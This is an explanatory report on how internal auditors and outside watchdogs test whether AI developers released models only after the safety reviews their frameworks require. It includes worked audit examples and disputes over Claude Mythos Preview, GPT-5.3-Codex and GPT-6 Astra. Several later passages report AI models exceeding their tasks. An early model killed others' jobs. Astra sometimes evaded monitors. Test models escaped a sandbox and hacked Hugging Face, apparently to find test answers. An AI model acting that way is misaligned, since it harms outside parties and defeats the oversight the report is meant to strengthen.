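A release is an exception only if it broke a rule in force on its release date, so the auditor needs a dated list of rules before looking at any release. Anthropic makes this fairly easy, because its policy's changelog dates each version. For example, a release on 10 April 2026 falls under version 3.1, and one on 10 May falls under version 3.2. The company also promises to publish each version on or before the day it takes effect.

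OpenAI promises to publish material updates to its Frontier Governance Framework, and the reasons for them, within 30 days of making them. The public text could therefore be out of date for up to a month. An internal auditor should use the company's own record of when it adopted each update, because a test against the old text could report a breach that never happened or miss a real one.

The auditor then has to turn the framework's text into something testable. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways to do this. A reviewer can grade each commitment as written, score the maturity of the company's processes, or translate the commitments into specific controls and check whether each is in place.

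An auditor can compare dates only if the company's controls are specific. For example, "The safety committee approves each version before any outside user has access" specifies who approves, what they approve, who gets access and which event comes first, whereas a promise to "assess models before deployment" doesn't establish which dates to compare.

### Listing every release

In auditing, the "population" is the full list of items to test. For model releases, the auditor builds this list from deployment logs and public changelogs, not from the company's register of safety committee approvals. A release that skipped the committee has no entry in the register, so an auditor who started there would miss it.

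Auditors of ordinary IT systems test change management the same way. They take a list of changes from the live system and look for the ticket that authorised each one.

Audit standards support this approach. Under PCAOB's *AS 1105*, the US standard on audit evidence, auditors who use information produced by the company should test its accuracy and completeness, or test the company's controls over them. The Center for Audit Quality (2019), a US organisation for firms that audit public companies, notes that a control that relies on system-generated reports is effective only if those reports are accurate and complete. Both sources concern financial audits, but an incomplete list would undermine a test of model releases in the same way.

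A developer's logs may record billions of requests, but the auditor needs only the earliest time for each combination of snapshot, audience and safeguards, which a database query can return. If the logs record when the company switched on access for a combination, that time is better, because the first request may come hours later.

Logs will not show every release. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "portfolio blindness" for audits that check a company's most visible or best-behaved system and miss riskier ones. Its examples of what a developer may be running include preview builds for partners, versions fine-tuned for particular customers, and custom weights in a data centre that the customer controls. Requests to a model in a customer's data centre may not reach the developer's servers, so the auditor also needs the records of weight transfers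 and the contracts that cover them.

To check that the list is complete, the auditor takes releases from sources that weren't used to build it, such as invoices, support tickets and cloud platforms' release notes, and looks for each one on the list. If one is missing, the logs have a gap or the query has a mistake. The auditor should also run the query personally, or watch someone run it, and keep a copy of its text, because a filter that leaves out one type of customer account could remove exactly the releases that skipped review.

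Compute accounting, in which a company tracks what it uses its computing power for, would be a stronger check than comparing records, because an unlisted model still needs chips to run. But Brundage and colleagues consider it technically hard to do well, so most auditors will have to rely on comparing records for now.

The hypothetical developer's logs contain 38 release events. The public changelog has two entries that the logs lack. One is a launch on a reseller's cloud platform, where the model ran on the reseller's servers, and the other may or may not describe a release. The auditor keeps both for now, for a total of 40.

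### Matching each release to an approval

The auditor matches releases to approvals in two passes. In the first, the auditor uses launch tickets and project names to look for a candidate approval for each event, and finds one for 34 of the invented developer's 40 events. In the second, the auditor checks whether the candidate covers the release by comparing the snapshot, audience and safeguards.

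To compare snapshots, the auditor can hash the approved weights and the weights that the servers loaded. Different hashes don't always indicate a problem, because developers often convert weights to a less precise number format to make a model run faster, which changes the hash. The approval should therefore list the hash of the converted file, or the company should keep a record linking the two files and showing who judged the conversion harmless. If neither record exists, the auditor can compare the two models' outputs statistically, a method that Brundage and colleagues suggest for confirming that an audited model is the deployed one.

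The audience check is simpler. An approval for a trial with 20 partners does not cover a launch to every subscriber.

Safeguards need a separate check because they can change while the weights stay the same. Brundage and colleagues call this "configuration drift" and give examples such as a relaxed filter, a new tool for the model, or a different safety classifier. The auditor compares the settings on release day with those in the approval.

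One approval may cover several releases, and one release may need several approvals, in which case the last one counts.

At the invented developer, 32 of the 34 candidates pass these checks. The other two are for the wrong snapshot. In one case, engineers retrained a customer-service model after its approval to make it refuse fewer harmless requests. In the other, someone released an earlier snapshot of a coding model than the one the committee had approved.

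The auditor investigates the six unmatched events by hand:

| Event | What the auditor finds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Partner trial, March | The rule did not yet cover partners | Out of scope |
| Partner trial, May | The rule did not yet cover partners | Out of scope |
| Small speech-transcription model | The framework exempts models of this type | Out of scope |
| Changelog entry | It announced a new price and released nothing | Out of scope |
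| Launch on a reseller's platform | The approval for the API launch also covered resellers | Approved in time |
| Partner trial, 14 October | The committee never saw the model | No review |

An auditor should require as much evidence that a release is out of scope as that it was approved. Each out-of-scope decision removes a possible exception, so a company could improve its result by reclassifying its worst releases. For the transcription model, the auditor needs the framework's exemption and proof that the model met the exemption's conditions on the release date.

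### Gaps, tolerance and explanations

Next, the auditor calculates the review gap and documentation lag for each release in scope. Of the 32 releases that passed the matching checks, 29 had approval before launch. The other three had review gaps of −1, −4 and −19 days. Fourteen releases needed a system card, and all 14 cards were published on time. One of these cards was for the release that the committee approved 19 days after launch, so an outsider comparing the launch and card dates would have seen nothing wrong.

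The auditor also needs a tolerance, the largest discrepancy to ignore. It should allow only for imprecise clocks, and the auditor should set it before seeing the results. Fifteen minutes is reasonable for an approval if both times come from company servers. A one-day tolerance would exclude the release that the committee approved a day late from the findings, even though people used an unapproved model that day.

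If a company has recorded only dates, the auditor should report a release with a review gap of 0 as undetermined unless another record gives the times.

The people responsible for each apparent exception then explain it and supply a record made before the auditor asked. A properly authorised emergency or a decision written up late may clear the release. Signed assurances from managers are weaker evidence. Homewood and colleagues group them with organisation charts as evidence of how a company intends to govern itself, whereas approval emails and request tickets show how it carries out its policies.

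Documents may also be false. The PCAOB does not expect auditors to be experts in authentication, but it expects them to change or add procedures when there are signs that a document may not be authentic. If only the author of an approval email can produce it, the auditor should look for it in the recipients' mailboxes.

One team at the invented developer says the release approved four days late was an emergency, because users were tricking the previous version into giving dangerous advice. The company's emergency procedure lets the safety lead on duty authorise such a fix, but nobody asked the safety lead, so the release remains an exception.

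### The year's results

Removing the four events that were out of scope leaves 36 releases, of which six are exceptions:

| Release | Finding | Days without a valid approval | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat app update | Approved late | 1 | The company brought the launch forward but not the committee's meeting |
| Patched API model | Approved late | 4 | The team did not follow the emergency procedure |
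| Reasoning mode for subscribers | Approved late | 19 | The product team assumed that a new mode needed no approval |
| Customer-service model | Different snapshot approved | 12 | Engineers retrained the model after approval |
| Coding model | Different snapshot approved | 45 | Someone released an earlier snapshot |
| October partner trial | No review | 78 by 31 December | The partnerships team knew about the new rule and went ahead anyway |

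The exception rate is 6 ÷ 36, or 16.7%. With a tolerance of one day it would have been 13.9%, and with five days, 11.1%.

The rate counts a one-day delay the same as a release with no review, so the auditor should also rate how serious each exception is. That depends on how many people had access and for how long, what the model could do, and what the committee eventually found. By these measures, the October trial is probably the worst. Nobody knew whether the model was dangerous, and eleven partner companies were still using it when the auditor discovered the trial. An auditor who finds something like this should tell the company immediately, without waiting for the final report.

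An average would be even less informative. If the 30 releases approved in time, including the one on the reseller's platform, had an average review gap of 4 days, the average for all 33 releases with a valid approval would be (30 × 4 − 1 − 4 − 19) ÷ 33, or 2.9 days. A board that saw only this number might conclude that the committee usually approved models about three days before launch. The October trial would not affect the average because it has no review gap.

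Starting from the approval register would also have missed the trial. The register has 37 entries, three of them for models that the company never launched. Testing the other 34 would have produced five exceptions, a rate of 14.7%, which is too close to the true rate for anyone to have suspected a problem. The company did not announce private trials, so the public changelog did not list this one either, and only the logs recorded that the partners had access.

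The auditor can still use the register for a test in the opposite direction, checking that the three approved but unlaunched models never reached users. If any of them did, the list of releases was incomplete.

Schuett explains that boards need someone to do this work because non-executive directors work part-time and depend on executives for information. An executive at the invented developer could have truthfully told the board that every model in the register had an approval. In Schuett's account, internal audit tells the board how far it can trust such reports.

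Gomez and colleagues give an example of how an auditor might write up a finding, with a risk rating, the likely impact, a recommendation, management's response and the person responsible for the fix. A report on release dates should also state the tolerance, the reason for each out-of-scope decision, and any releases the auditor could not test.

### Flaws in design and in operation

The March, May and October partner trials looked the same in the logs. Each time, an outside company used a model that the safety committee had not approved. In the spring, the control's design was flawed because no rule required sign-off before partner access, so the partnerships team could have followed every rule and still released an unreviewed model. By October, the rule covered partners but the team ignored it, which is a failure in operation.

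To fix a design flaw, the company has to rewrite the rule, as it did on 1 July. That would not have prevented the October trial, because the team already knew about the requirement. The company needs consequences for breaking the rule, or software that makes it harder to break, to prevent similar violations.

An auditor who tests only for compliance can miss design flaws, because a release that no rule covers is never an exception. The auditor should therefore review the out-of-scope list for releases that the rules ought to have covered, and report these separately. Combining them with the exceptions would distort the exception rate. If the auditor had applied the July rule to the whole year, the two spring trials would have counted as exceptions, making eight in 38 releases, or 21.1%. If the auditor had applied the old rule to the whole year, the October trial would have been out of scope,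 leaving five exceptions in 35, or 14.3%.

The two snapshot errors also suggest a design flaw. If the company's approval form had a field for the model's name but not for its snapshot, the committee could have completed every form correctly without specifying which weights it was approving, and the engineers could have believed they were releasing an approved model.

A better design would have the company's deployment software refuse to serve any snapshot whose hash is missing from the register. This preventive control stops an unapproved release, whereas comparing dates only detects one afterward. The auditor can test it by trying to deploy an unapproved dummy model in a test environment. Software repeats the same steps each time, so a few attempts may be enough, provided the auditor also checks who can change or override it. The list of overrides is the first place to look for exceptions.

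### Every release or a sample

Auditors often test a random sample, because checking each item by hand can take hours. For model releases, a sample gives surprisingly weak assurance. Suppose an auditor tests 25 releases and finds no exceptions. If the true exception rate is p, the chance of 25 clean results in a row is (1 − p)^25. To find the highest rate that the auditor cannot rule out with 95% confidence, set this chance to 5%:

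(1 − p)^25 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/25) ≈ 0.113

If an auditor samples 25 releases and finds no exceptions, the true exception rate could still be as high as about 11%. At a company with 400 releases a year, that could mean more than 40 went out without a valid approval. To rule out a rate of 1% or more, the auditor would need 299 clean results, which may be more releases than the company had.

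The formula assumes that the population is much larger than the sample, so it overstates the uncertainty when the population is small. If an auditor sampled 25 of 36 releases and found no exceptions, they could rule out three or more exceptions among the 36 at 95% confidence. They could not rule out two, and one of those could be a release that nobody had reviewed.

At the invented developer, a random sample of 25 would almost certainly have found at least one of the six exceptions, but it would have had an 11 in 36 (31%) chance of leaving out the October trial. In that case, the auditor might have reported a few late approvals and never learned that partners were using an unreviewed model.

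Testing every release avoids this problem and does not have to take much longer, because software can do most of the matching. Here the auditor had to investigate only 11 of the 40 events by hand: the six without a candidate approval, the three with late approvals and the two with the wrong snapshot.

Amendments to the PCAOB's US audit standards specify what auditors should consider when they investigate items that their tests have identified (Federal Register, 2024). The amendments also cover electronic information that a company obtained from outside and gave to the auditor. For model releases, this would include a cloud reseller's usage records, which the auditor should check against the reseller's own copy if possible.

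Even when software tests every release, it may match one to the wrong approval, so the auditor should read the complete files for some of the releases that passed. Sampling also suits questions that software cannot easily answer, such as whether the committee had the final test results when it decided. Gomez and colleagues suggest checking whether any deployment went ahead despite documented, unresolved safety concerns, and whether the framework ever stopped or changed a decision. If a committee has approved every model on time and never asked for a change, the auditor should find out how closely it examines the models.

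Once the query exists, the company can run it every day. Gomez and colleagues call such automated checking continuous auditing and consider it best suited to technical systems, such as access controls and logging, that need checks in near real time. A daily check could have exposed the October trial within a day. Someone also has to test the checking software. The safety team could respond to the daily alerts so that internal audit only tests whether they work and stays out of release decisions.

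### Independence and access to logs

Schuett warns that internal auditors can start to serve the senior managers they are supposed to check. The risk is lower if they report to the board, especially if the board also controls the lead auditor's pay and dismissal.

Few people understand both auditing and AI deployment systems, so a company may recruit auditors from its own technical or safety teams. Gomez and colleagues point out that these auditors may then review controls they recently helped to design, and recommend a cooling-off period. At the invented developer, nobody who had sat on the safety committee that year, or built its register, should have run the test.

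Gomez and colleagues also compare in-house teams, outside firms and a mixture of the two. The mixture seems to suit the date comparison well, because an employee could run the query inside the company's systems while an outside specialist watches and checks the matching. An entirely outside team would look more independent but would need wider access to sensitive records.

A fully internal audit may satisfy the board but not the public. Brundage and colleagues argue that internal auditors are not independent enough to provide credible assurance on their own.

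Access to logs is the most likely source of disagreement. Under professional standards, internal auditors should have unrestricted access to the information they need, but Homewood and colleagues rate system logs as highly confidential, partly because they can expose personal data and trade secrets. To compare dates, the auditor needs only the time, the snapshot's identifier, the type of customer and the settings in force. Engineers can remove users' prompts and the model's answers, and a hash lets the auditor compare weights without seeing them. Companies can therefore protect sensitive information by limiting what the auditor sees, so security is a poor reason to refuse access.

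If a company refuses access, the auditor has to say so. Gomez and colleagues recommend giving only limited assurance and explaining how the missing evidence affects the conclusions. Brundage and colleagues go further and argue that auditors should draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without adequate justification. If the auditor could not test a release because the logs were gone, the report should list it as untested, since counting it as clean would reward the company for deleting its records.

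Homewood and colleagues warn that staff who expect a reviewer to read their messages may censor themselves or move sensitive discussions to channels that keep no record. Interviews may partly make up for this, because employees sometimes tell reviewers about problems they have not reported to their managers.

### What developers do now

No AI developer appears to have published a comparison like this for a full year of releases. Anthropic came closest with the 2024 review that found its three-day lapse, but the published findings do not list releases and approvals. Its current policy requires further internal and outside reviews but does not mention publishing their results.

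OpenAI describes "ongoing legal and compliance reviews" to ensure that its risk management follows its Frontier Governance Framework. It also assesses the framework at least once every 12 months. For the purposes of the EU Code, it promises to draft and carry out a remediation plan if it finds that it has not followed the framework. The framework does not mention an internal audit function. Legal and compliance staff usually belong to the second line in the Three Lines Model, so they may report to the same executives who approve launches.

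According to Homewood and colleagues, G42, an AI company based in Abu Dhabi, had also committed to outside compliance reviews by May 2025.

Some developers may already have many of the records and staff needed for this comparison. OpenAI says that it undergoes SOC 2 Type II audits, in which an outside firm tests whether a company's security controls worked over a period of months. These audits normally cover change management, which includes checking that software changes were authorised before they went live. A company that passes should already have logs and tickets, and staff who are used to producing them. But a SOC 2 auditor can accept an engineering manager's approval of a software update even if the safety committee never approved the model that the update released.

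## What outsiders can establish from public records

Watchdogs cannot see a developer's logs or approval tickets, so they rely on what the company and its partners publish. They can often prove that a safety document came out late, but they rarely have a sign-off date, so they usually have to infer whether the review was also late.

### Who checks, and how

The Midas Project, the nonprofit that questioned Google about the Gemini 3 Deep Think upgrade, does this work most systematically. It uses its Watchtower dashboard to track changes to AI companies' safety policies and cases where it believes a company has broken one.

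The Midas Project (2025) also graded the sixteen companies that promised at the 2024 Seoul summit to put risk policies in place by 10 February 2025. It announced the grades nine days after the deadline. Ten of the sixteen, including Meta, xAI and Mistral AI, had not publicly fulfilled every part of the promise. Six companies got an F, and the highest grade was Anthropic's B-. Anyone could check whether a company had published a policy in time, but the grades also reflected the project's opinion of the policies' contents.

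Other people do similar work less formally. AI Lab Watch, a website by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, has scored the leading developers on their safety practices. Journalists at Fortune, TIME and Transformer asked many of the questions whose answers established what happened with Gemini 2.5 Pro. On LessWrong, a forum popular with people who work on AI safety, writers compare new system cards with the companies' policies line by line.

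Outsiders can start by saving copies of the announcement, the safety document and the company's policy, preferably in a web archive. They can then work out when each group got access to the model and which version of the policy applied on each date. Anthropic has published a "redline", a copy that marks what changed, for several updates to its Responsible Scaling Policy.

The watchdog should then ask the company to explain and publish the reply alongside the dates and the exact words of the rule. The reply may correct a mistake, and it commits the company to one version of events. A week later, Midas could test Google's account of Deep Think only because a spokesperson had already said which model it ran on.

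Outsiders can make some checks without internal records. Gallagher describes one from August 2025, when xAI published a framework that barred it from deploying any model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. One week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had a MASK score of 71.9%. The limit, the score and both dates were public, so the check didn't require guessing what xAI knew at launch.

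xAI replied that the limit did not apply because the model was for coding. Gallagher answers that the danger of losing control of a model is arguably greater when it acts on its own, as coding models often do. The public record settled the facts, and the two sides disagreed only about which models the rule covered.

### What outsiders can prove and what they infer

To prove late publication, a watchdog needs evidence that people could use the model, evidence that the document was not yet public, and a rule that set a deadline. To prove late review, it needs the sign-off date or other evidence that reveals it. Several kinds of indirect evidence exist, some much stronger than others.

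A company's admission is the strongest evidence. Microsoft eventually conceded that it had tested GPT-4 in India before its joint safety board with OpenAI approved it, and nobody outside the two companies could have established that from launch announcements. A system card can come close to an admission if it reports a test that the developer ran after release. If the company's framework required that test before release, part of the review was late, regardless of the sign-off date.

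A company's failure to give a date is the weakest evidence. Google's replies about Deep Think included no date for the evaluations or the approval. This would be expected if the review was late, but also if the press office did not want to discuss internal procedure. A watchdog should report that the company gave no date, without treating this as an admission that the review was late.

Outsiders can also work backward from a deadline. If a company's own rule requires it to publish within a fixed number of days of an internal event, and the company followed that rule, the event happened no more than that many days before publication. The weaker of two accusations about Claude Mythos Preview, which concerns its internal use, involves this kind of calculation.

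Comparing release dates with card dates cannot reveal a missing safeguard, because its absence doesn't change either date. For example, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous content. The gap affected Anthropic's assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons.

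Watchdogs also cannot compare dates for a model they have never heard of. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reported on 14 August that Anthropic had revealed one such model, which was more capable than Claude Mythos 5. According to the blogger thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the company planned to keep it for internal use.

### The Claude Mythos Preview timeline

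A careful reader can reconstruct a lot about Claude Mythos Preview because Anthropic published an unusual amount about it. The model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that Anthropic decided not to sell it generally. Instead, Anthropic gave access through its Project Glasswing programme to organisations that maintain important software.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| Just before 24 February | A small group tests the first deployable version for 24 hours |
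| 24 February | Staff begin using the model widely, and version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy takes effect |
| Several weeks before 7 April | Some outside partners get the model |
| 2 April | Version 3.1 of the policy takes effect |
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Project Glasswing and publishes the system card and a separate risk update |

Counting from 24 February, the documentation lag for staff is 42 days. Outsiders can't calculate the exact lag for partners, but it was at most 42 days, because Anthropic wrote in the risk update that it deployed the model internally before giving it to outside customers. It was probably at least 14 days, because Anthropic wrote in its announcement that many partners had been using the model for "several weeks".

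Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes how the company approved internal use, which makes this review easier to examine than usual. Staff could use earlier models as soon as tests during training suggested that a snapshot was ready. Early signs of the new model's abilities worried Anthropic, so it added a 24-hour check. During the check, the company kept the model out of tools such as Claude Code, where it could act on Anthropic's own systems. Specialists in alignment, interpretability and security ran about a dozen quick assessments and combined them into one recommendation, which research leaders reviewed before lifting the block.

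By this account, the review gap for most staff was positive, but outsiders cannot calculate its length because Anthropic did not publish the day or hour of the leaders' decision. The small testing group had the model earlier, and the decision covered only internal use. Anthropic gave no date for any approval of the partners' access.

Anthropic's first Risk Report seems to have come out on 24 February, the same day staff got Mythos. Under version 3.0, the report had to cover any internal model that Anthropic had determined could pose significant extra risks. If the report came out first, Mythos was not yet in use, but if staff already had the model, its absence from the report would need an explanation. Outsiders cannot tell which came first without the times of both events.

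### Whether the partners' access was a public deployment

*Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required*, an April 2026 LessWrong post, accused Anthropic of breaking its policy in one way and possibly in another. The writer considered the accusation about the partners the clearer one.

Anthropic had promised in version 3.0 that whenever it "publicly" deployed a model it judged significantly more capable than those in its latest Risk Report, it would publish a discussion of how the new model affected the report's analysis. Anthropic agreed that Mythos was significantly more capable than Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest model in that report, so the dispute is about which event, if any, counted as the public deployment.

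The writer starts from the system card, where Anthropic cites this promise when explaining its decisions about Mythos. That suggests Anthropic believed it had publicly deployed the model by 7 April, even though only selected organisations could use it, including the launch partners and about 40 others. If access for selected organisations counts as public, the writer argues, the launch partners' earlier access should count too, and the discussion was weeks late.

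The writer also thought excluding the launch partners from the rule was particularly risky. The partners include Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, so a dangerous model in their systems could affect much of the internet.

Rohin Shah, a safety researcher who does not work at Anthropic, disagreed in the comments. Shah thought the natural test was whether the general public could use the model, and in April nobody outside the selected organisations could. Shah suggested that Anthropic might have copied the passage in the card from an earlier one, or drafted it while still planning a general release.

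Other parts of the card support Shah. In a footnote, Anthropic explains that it changed a section heading from "Release decision process" because "the model has not been released". It also describes Mythos as the first model whose card it published without making the model generally available. The passage the writer relies on paraphrases the promise as applying "if we release a model" and does not contain the disputed words "publicly deploy". But Anthropic also wrote that it had decided "to release the model to a small number of partners". It evidently used "release" in two senses, so a reader cannot safely draw a definition from either.

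Shah's critics had two good replies. One commenter, who had lost patience with Anthropic for making promises that sound strong and later defending a narrower reading, argued that the company should not benefit from an ambiguity it created. Another pointed out that under Shah's reading, the policy would have rules for internal use and for general release but none for giving a model to a few outside organisations.

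Shah's reading fits the ordinary meaning of "public" better, so the charge of a breach seems unproven. The criticism of the policy is stronger, because a reporting rule is badly designed if a company can give its most dangerous model to outside organisations without triggering it, even if the company follows the rule perfectly. Anthropic's legal duties are a separate matter, since California's definition of deployment depends on what the partners were using the model for.

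### The 30-day clock

The writer was less sure about the other accusation, which concerns internal use. Version 3.0 also required Anthropic to publish a discussion within 30 days of "determining" that an internal model was in scope. A model was in scope if Anthropic determined that it could pose significant risks "above and beyond" those of its public models. Any model that Anthropic was using for "large-scale, fully autonomous research" was automatically in scope.

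If Anthropic had made that determination on 24 February, the deadline would have fallen on 26 March, or on 25 March if the first day counts as one of the 30. It published on 7 April, 12 or 13 days later. Working backward from the publication date gives the earliest determination that would have met the deadline:

earliest compliant determination = 7 April − 30 days = 8 March

If the first day counts, the earliest determination date that would meet the deadline is 9 March. The writer infers that Anthropic did not determine that Mythos was in scope before then, but this holds only if Anthropic obeyed its rule, which is the point in dispute. The public dates are consistent with three possibilities: Anthropic never determined that the model was in scope, so no deadline applied; it did so on or after 8 or 9 March and published in time; or it did so earlier and missed the deadline.

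Some evidence counts against a determination in February. Anthropic wrote in the system card that it "was not aware" of the level of risk from early versions when it first deployed them internally. It learned more from a few dozen significant incidents during internal use. In one incident, an early version took down other people's evaluation jobs after a researcher asked it to stop only one job. Testers in the 24-hour check had not caught the most worrying behaviour.

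## What a gap proves and what it does not

A review can be weak even when the dates are in the right order. Anthropic's 24-hour check of Claude Mythos Preview came before most staff could use the model, but it missed the model's most worrying behaviour. Dates in the wrong order are better evidence of a failure, but an auditor has to check several assumptions before relying on that evidence.

### From a negative gap to a failed control

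In the invented release C, the public could use a model from 5 March and the safety committee approved it on 9 March, a review gap of −4. The argument against the company is:

1. A rule required the committee to approve the model before the public could use it.
2. The sign-off date, 9 March, is the day the committee gave that approval.
3. Both dates are accurate and concern the same snapshot.
4. The public could use the model before the sign-off date.
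5. Therefore the control failed for this release.

The company's best reply about the rule is that it did not cover this launch, perhaps because the model was only a preview. The auditor should read the version of the rule in force on 5 March and, if the wording is unclear, check whether the company treated earlier launches as covered. If the committee approved the previous six previews before launch, the company evidently thought the rule covered previews. Being right about this may not help the company much, because if no rule covered a launch to the whole public, the control was badly designed.

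The company could also say that 9 March was only the day someone wrote up the decision, or the day the committee endorsed a decision that the chief executive could make alone. A message sent before 5 March giving permission would support either reply, if the sender had the authority to give it.

Records can be wrong or backdated, and the approval may cover a different snapshot of the model. Server logs and hashes of the weights are the best evidence on both points. Staff may backdate a late approval to hide it, but nobody has much reason to give a timely approval a later date. A company's own record of a −4-day gap (approval four days after release) is therefore fairly credible, while a record of a 2-day gap (approval two days before release) needs more checking.

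Finally, the company may have announced the model on 5 March but opened access gradually, so that only testers had it until 9 March. The access log for public accounts would show whether this happened.

Small doubts about each premise add up. If a watchdog is 90% sure of each of the four premises, and the doubts are independent, the chance that all four are true is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. For an internal auditor who has the logs and is 99% sure of each, the chance is about 96%.

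Even then, the argument proves only that the control failed once, not that the model was dangerous, that anyone meant to skip the review, or that the company does this often.

A late safety document does not prove that the review was late, though outsiders can argue that it was. For example, Google may have finished testing Gemini 2.5 Pro before release and held back the results.

Although launching a model before approval breaks the rule, a launch after approval doesn't prove that the review was good. The committee may have approved the model without a safeguard or assessment that the framework required, or without enough time to test.

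### GPT-5.3-Codex and the missing safeguards

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on 5 February 2026 and published its system card the same day, so the documentation lag was zero days. According to the card, an internal report informed the Safety Advisory Group's finding that the cyber safeguards sufficiently minimised the risks. The card gives no date for that finding, but nothing in it suggests that the finding came after launch.

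The model was the first that OpenAI treated as "High" in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. It passed the thresholds on all three of the company's cyber benchmarks and succeeded in 80% of simulated network attack scenarios, compared with 53% for GPT-5.2-Codex. OpenAI was not certain that the model had reached the High level, but could not rule it out.

OpenAI's framework requires safeguards for models with High cyber risk, in case the model itself deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. The Midas Project said that OpenAI did not appear to have put these in place before launch, as Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*. If Midas is right, OpenAI broke its framework, and therefore SB 53, even though the launch's public dates showed no problem.

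OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had clarified the intent in the system card. It reads the framework as requiring the extra safeguards only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI said that the model had not shown such autonomy, based on indirect tests and the judgment of internal experts, including the SAG, but acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure it.

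The card has evidence for both sides. OpenAI wrote that the simulated attack results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". Apollo Research, which tested a near-final version, scored the model 0.88 out of 1 on its ability to sabotage AI research, compared with 0.75 for GPT-5.2. Apollo noted that such gains may weaken safety arguments that depend mainly on a model being unable to do harm. But Apollo also found that the model rarely deceived people covertly. The model also solved none of the challenges in the security firm Irregular's test of planning and carrying out multi-stage cyber operations.

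OpenAI used different standards of proof for cyber capability and autonomy. It assumed the model had High cyber capability because it could not rule that out, but concluded from indirect tests that the model lacked autonomy. If it had been as cautious about autonomy, it would arguably have needed the safeguards even under its own reading.

Several outsiders rejected that reading. Nathan Calvin, general counsel at the advocacy group Encode, said on X that the documents did not look ambiguous. According to Gallagher, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, reached the same conclusion. Gallagher adds that OpenAI acknowledged on page 29 of the card that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

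Midas also argued that OpenAI should have clarified an unclear rule before the release. This is the hardest criticism to answer, because OpenAI published the clarification with the model. An internal auditor would ask when OpenAI settled on its reading. If the SAG had recorded that reading in an earlier decision, OpenAI applied the rule as it already understood it. If someone first wrote it down while drafting the card, OpenAI probably adjusted the rule to fit the launch.

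The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

### The missing risk tiers

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, published in May 2026, covers four categories of risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct or shut down a model. OpenAI rates how dangerous a model is using tiers numbered 1 to 3.

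Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that the system cards OpenAI has published since then do not assign these tiers. The releases were a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. Midas alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times in the year. OpenAI told Forlini that it was "confident" in its compliance. It said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach, and that the newer framework explained how its practices align with specific regulations.

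The cards contain ratings under the older framework. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rates all three models in the family as High in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) of Astra, published the day Astra was released, says the model reached "Critical" in cybersecurity.

For cyberattacks, readers lose little without the tiers, because tier 2 closely matches the older framework's definition of High and tier 3 closely matches OpenAI's description of Astra's Critical abilities. For harmful manipulation, OpenAI has not yet described any tiers. It calls its approach "exploratory" and prefers to manage the risk by monitoring models after launch.

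Loss of control is the serious omission. According to Midas, as reported by Forlini, the older framework does not assess this category. Under the newer framework, a tier 1 model can complete complex tasks but deceives people only in narrow, heavily prompted situations. A tier 2 model works about as well as a human expert on long tasks and can "reliably" evade detection, including by monitors that read its reasoning.

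OpenAI wrote in the overview that Astra could "sometimes" evade its internal monitors when asked to carry out certain sabotage tasks, and that it was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model in the GPT-5.6 family. Someone needed to decide whether "sometimes" was close enough to "reliably" to put Astra in tier 2, but the public doesn't know whether anyone did.

Whether the omission broke the law depends on the wording of OpenAI's commitments. OpenAI commits to estimating risks with tiers "where appropriate and practicable", so it could argue that tiers were not yet practicable for loss of control. Its promise to publish details of its assessments at launch does not specifically mention the tiers, so the charge that it failed to publish them is uncertain.

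OpenAI also says it reviews the tiers "for each systemic risk category" when deciding whether to accept the remaining risk. This promise is harder to avoid because it lacks the qualifier "where practicable". An internal auditor should look for a record that someone considered Astra's loss-of-control tier before the sign-off date. If there is one, OpenAI kept this promise without telling the public the result. Otherwise, the approval was incomplete, even if it came weeks before launch.

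### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has since sued OpenAI, but apparently over a different matter. In September 2026 his office opened a formal investigation into a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, and he sued on 16 November. *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (California Department of Justice, 2026) states that the office was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with state law.

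OpenAI's own models carried out the attack in July. The company was testing how well they could hack, with their usual safety filters switched off, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. The models escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, apparently looking for the answers to the test. The complaint describes about 700 AI agents attacking for roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

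Bonta alleges that OpenAI developed and tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards or monitoring and misled the public about its safety practices. According to the complaint, OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 incidents of losing control of agents during testing but disclosed only 27 publicly. OpenAI's spokesperson answered that the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

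The suit makes claims under California's Unfair Competition Law and for public nuisance, which concerns harm to rights a community shares. Neither Xinhua nor Boone mentions SB 53, GPT-5.3-Codex or the risk tiers, and the attorney general does not appear to have brought a case over either of Midas's complaints.

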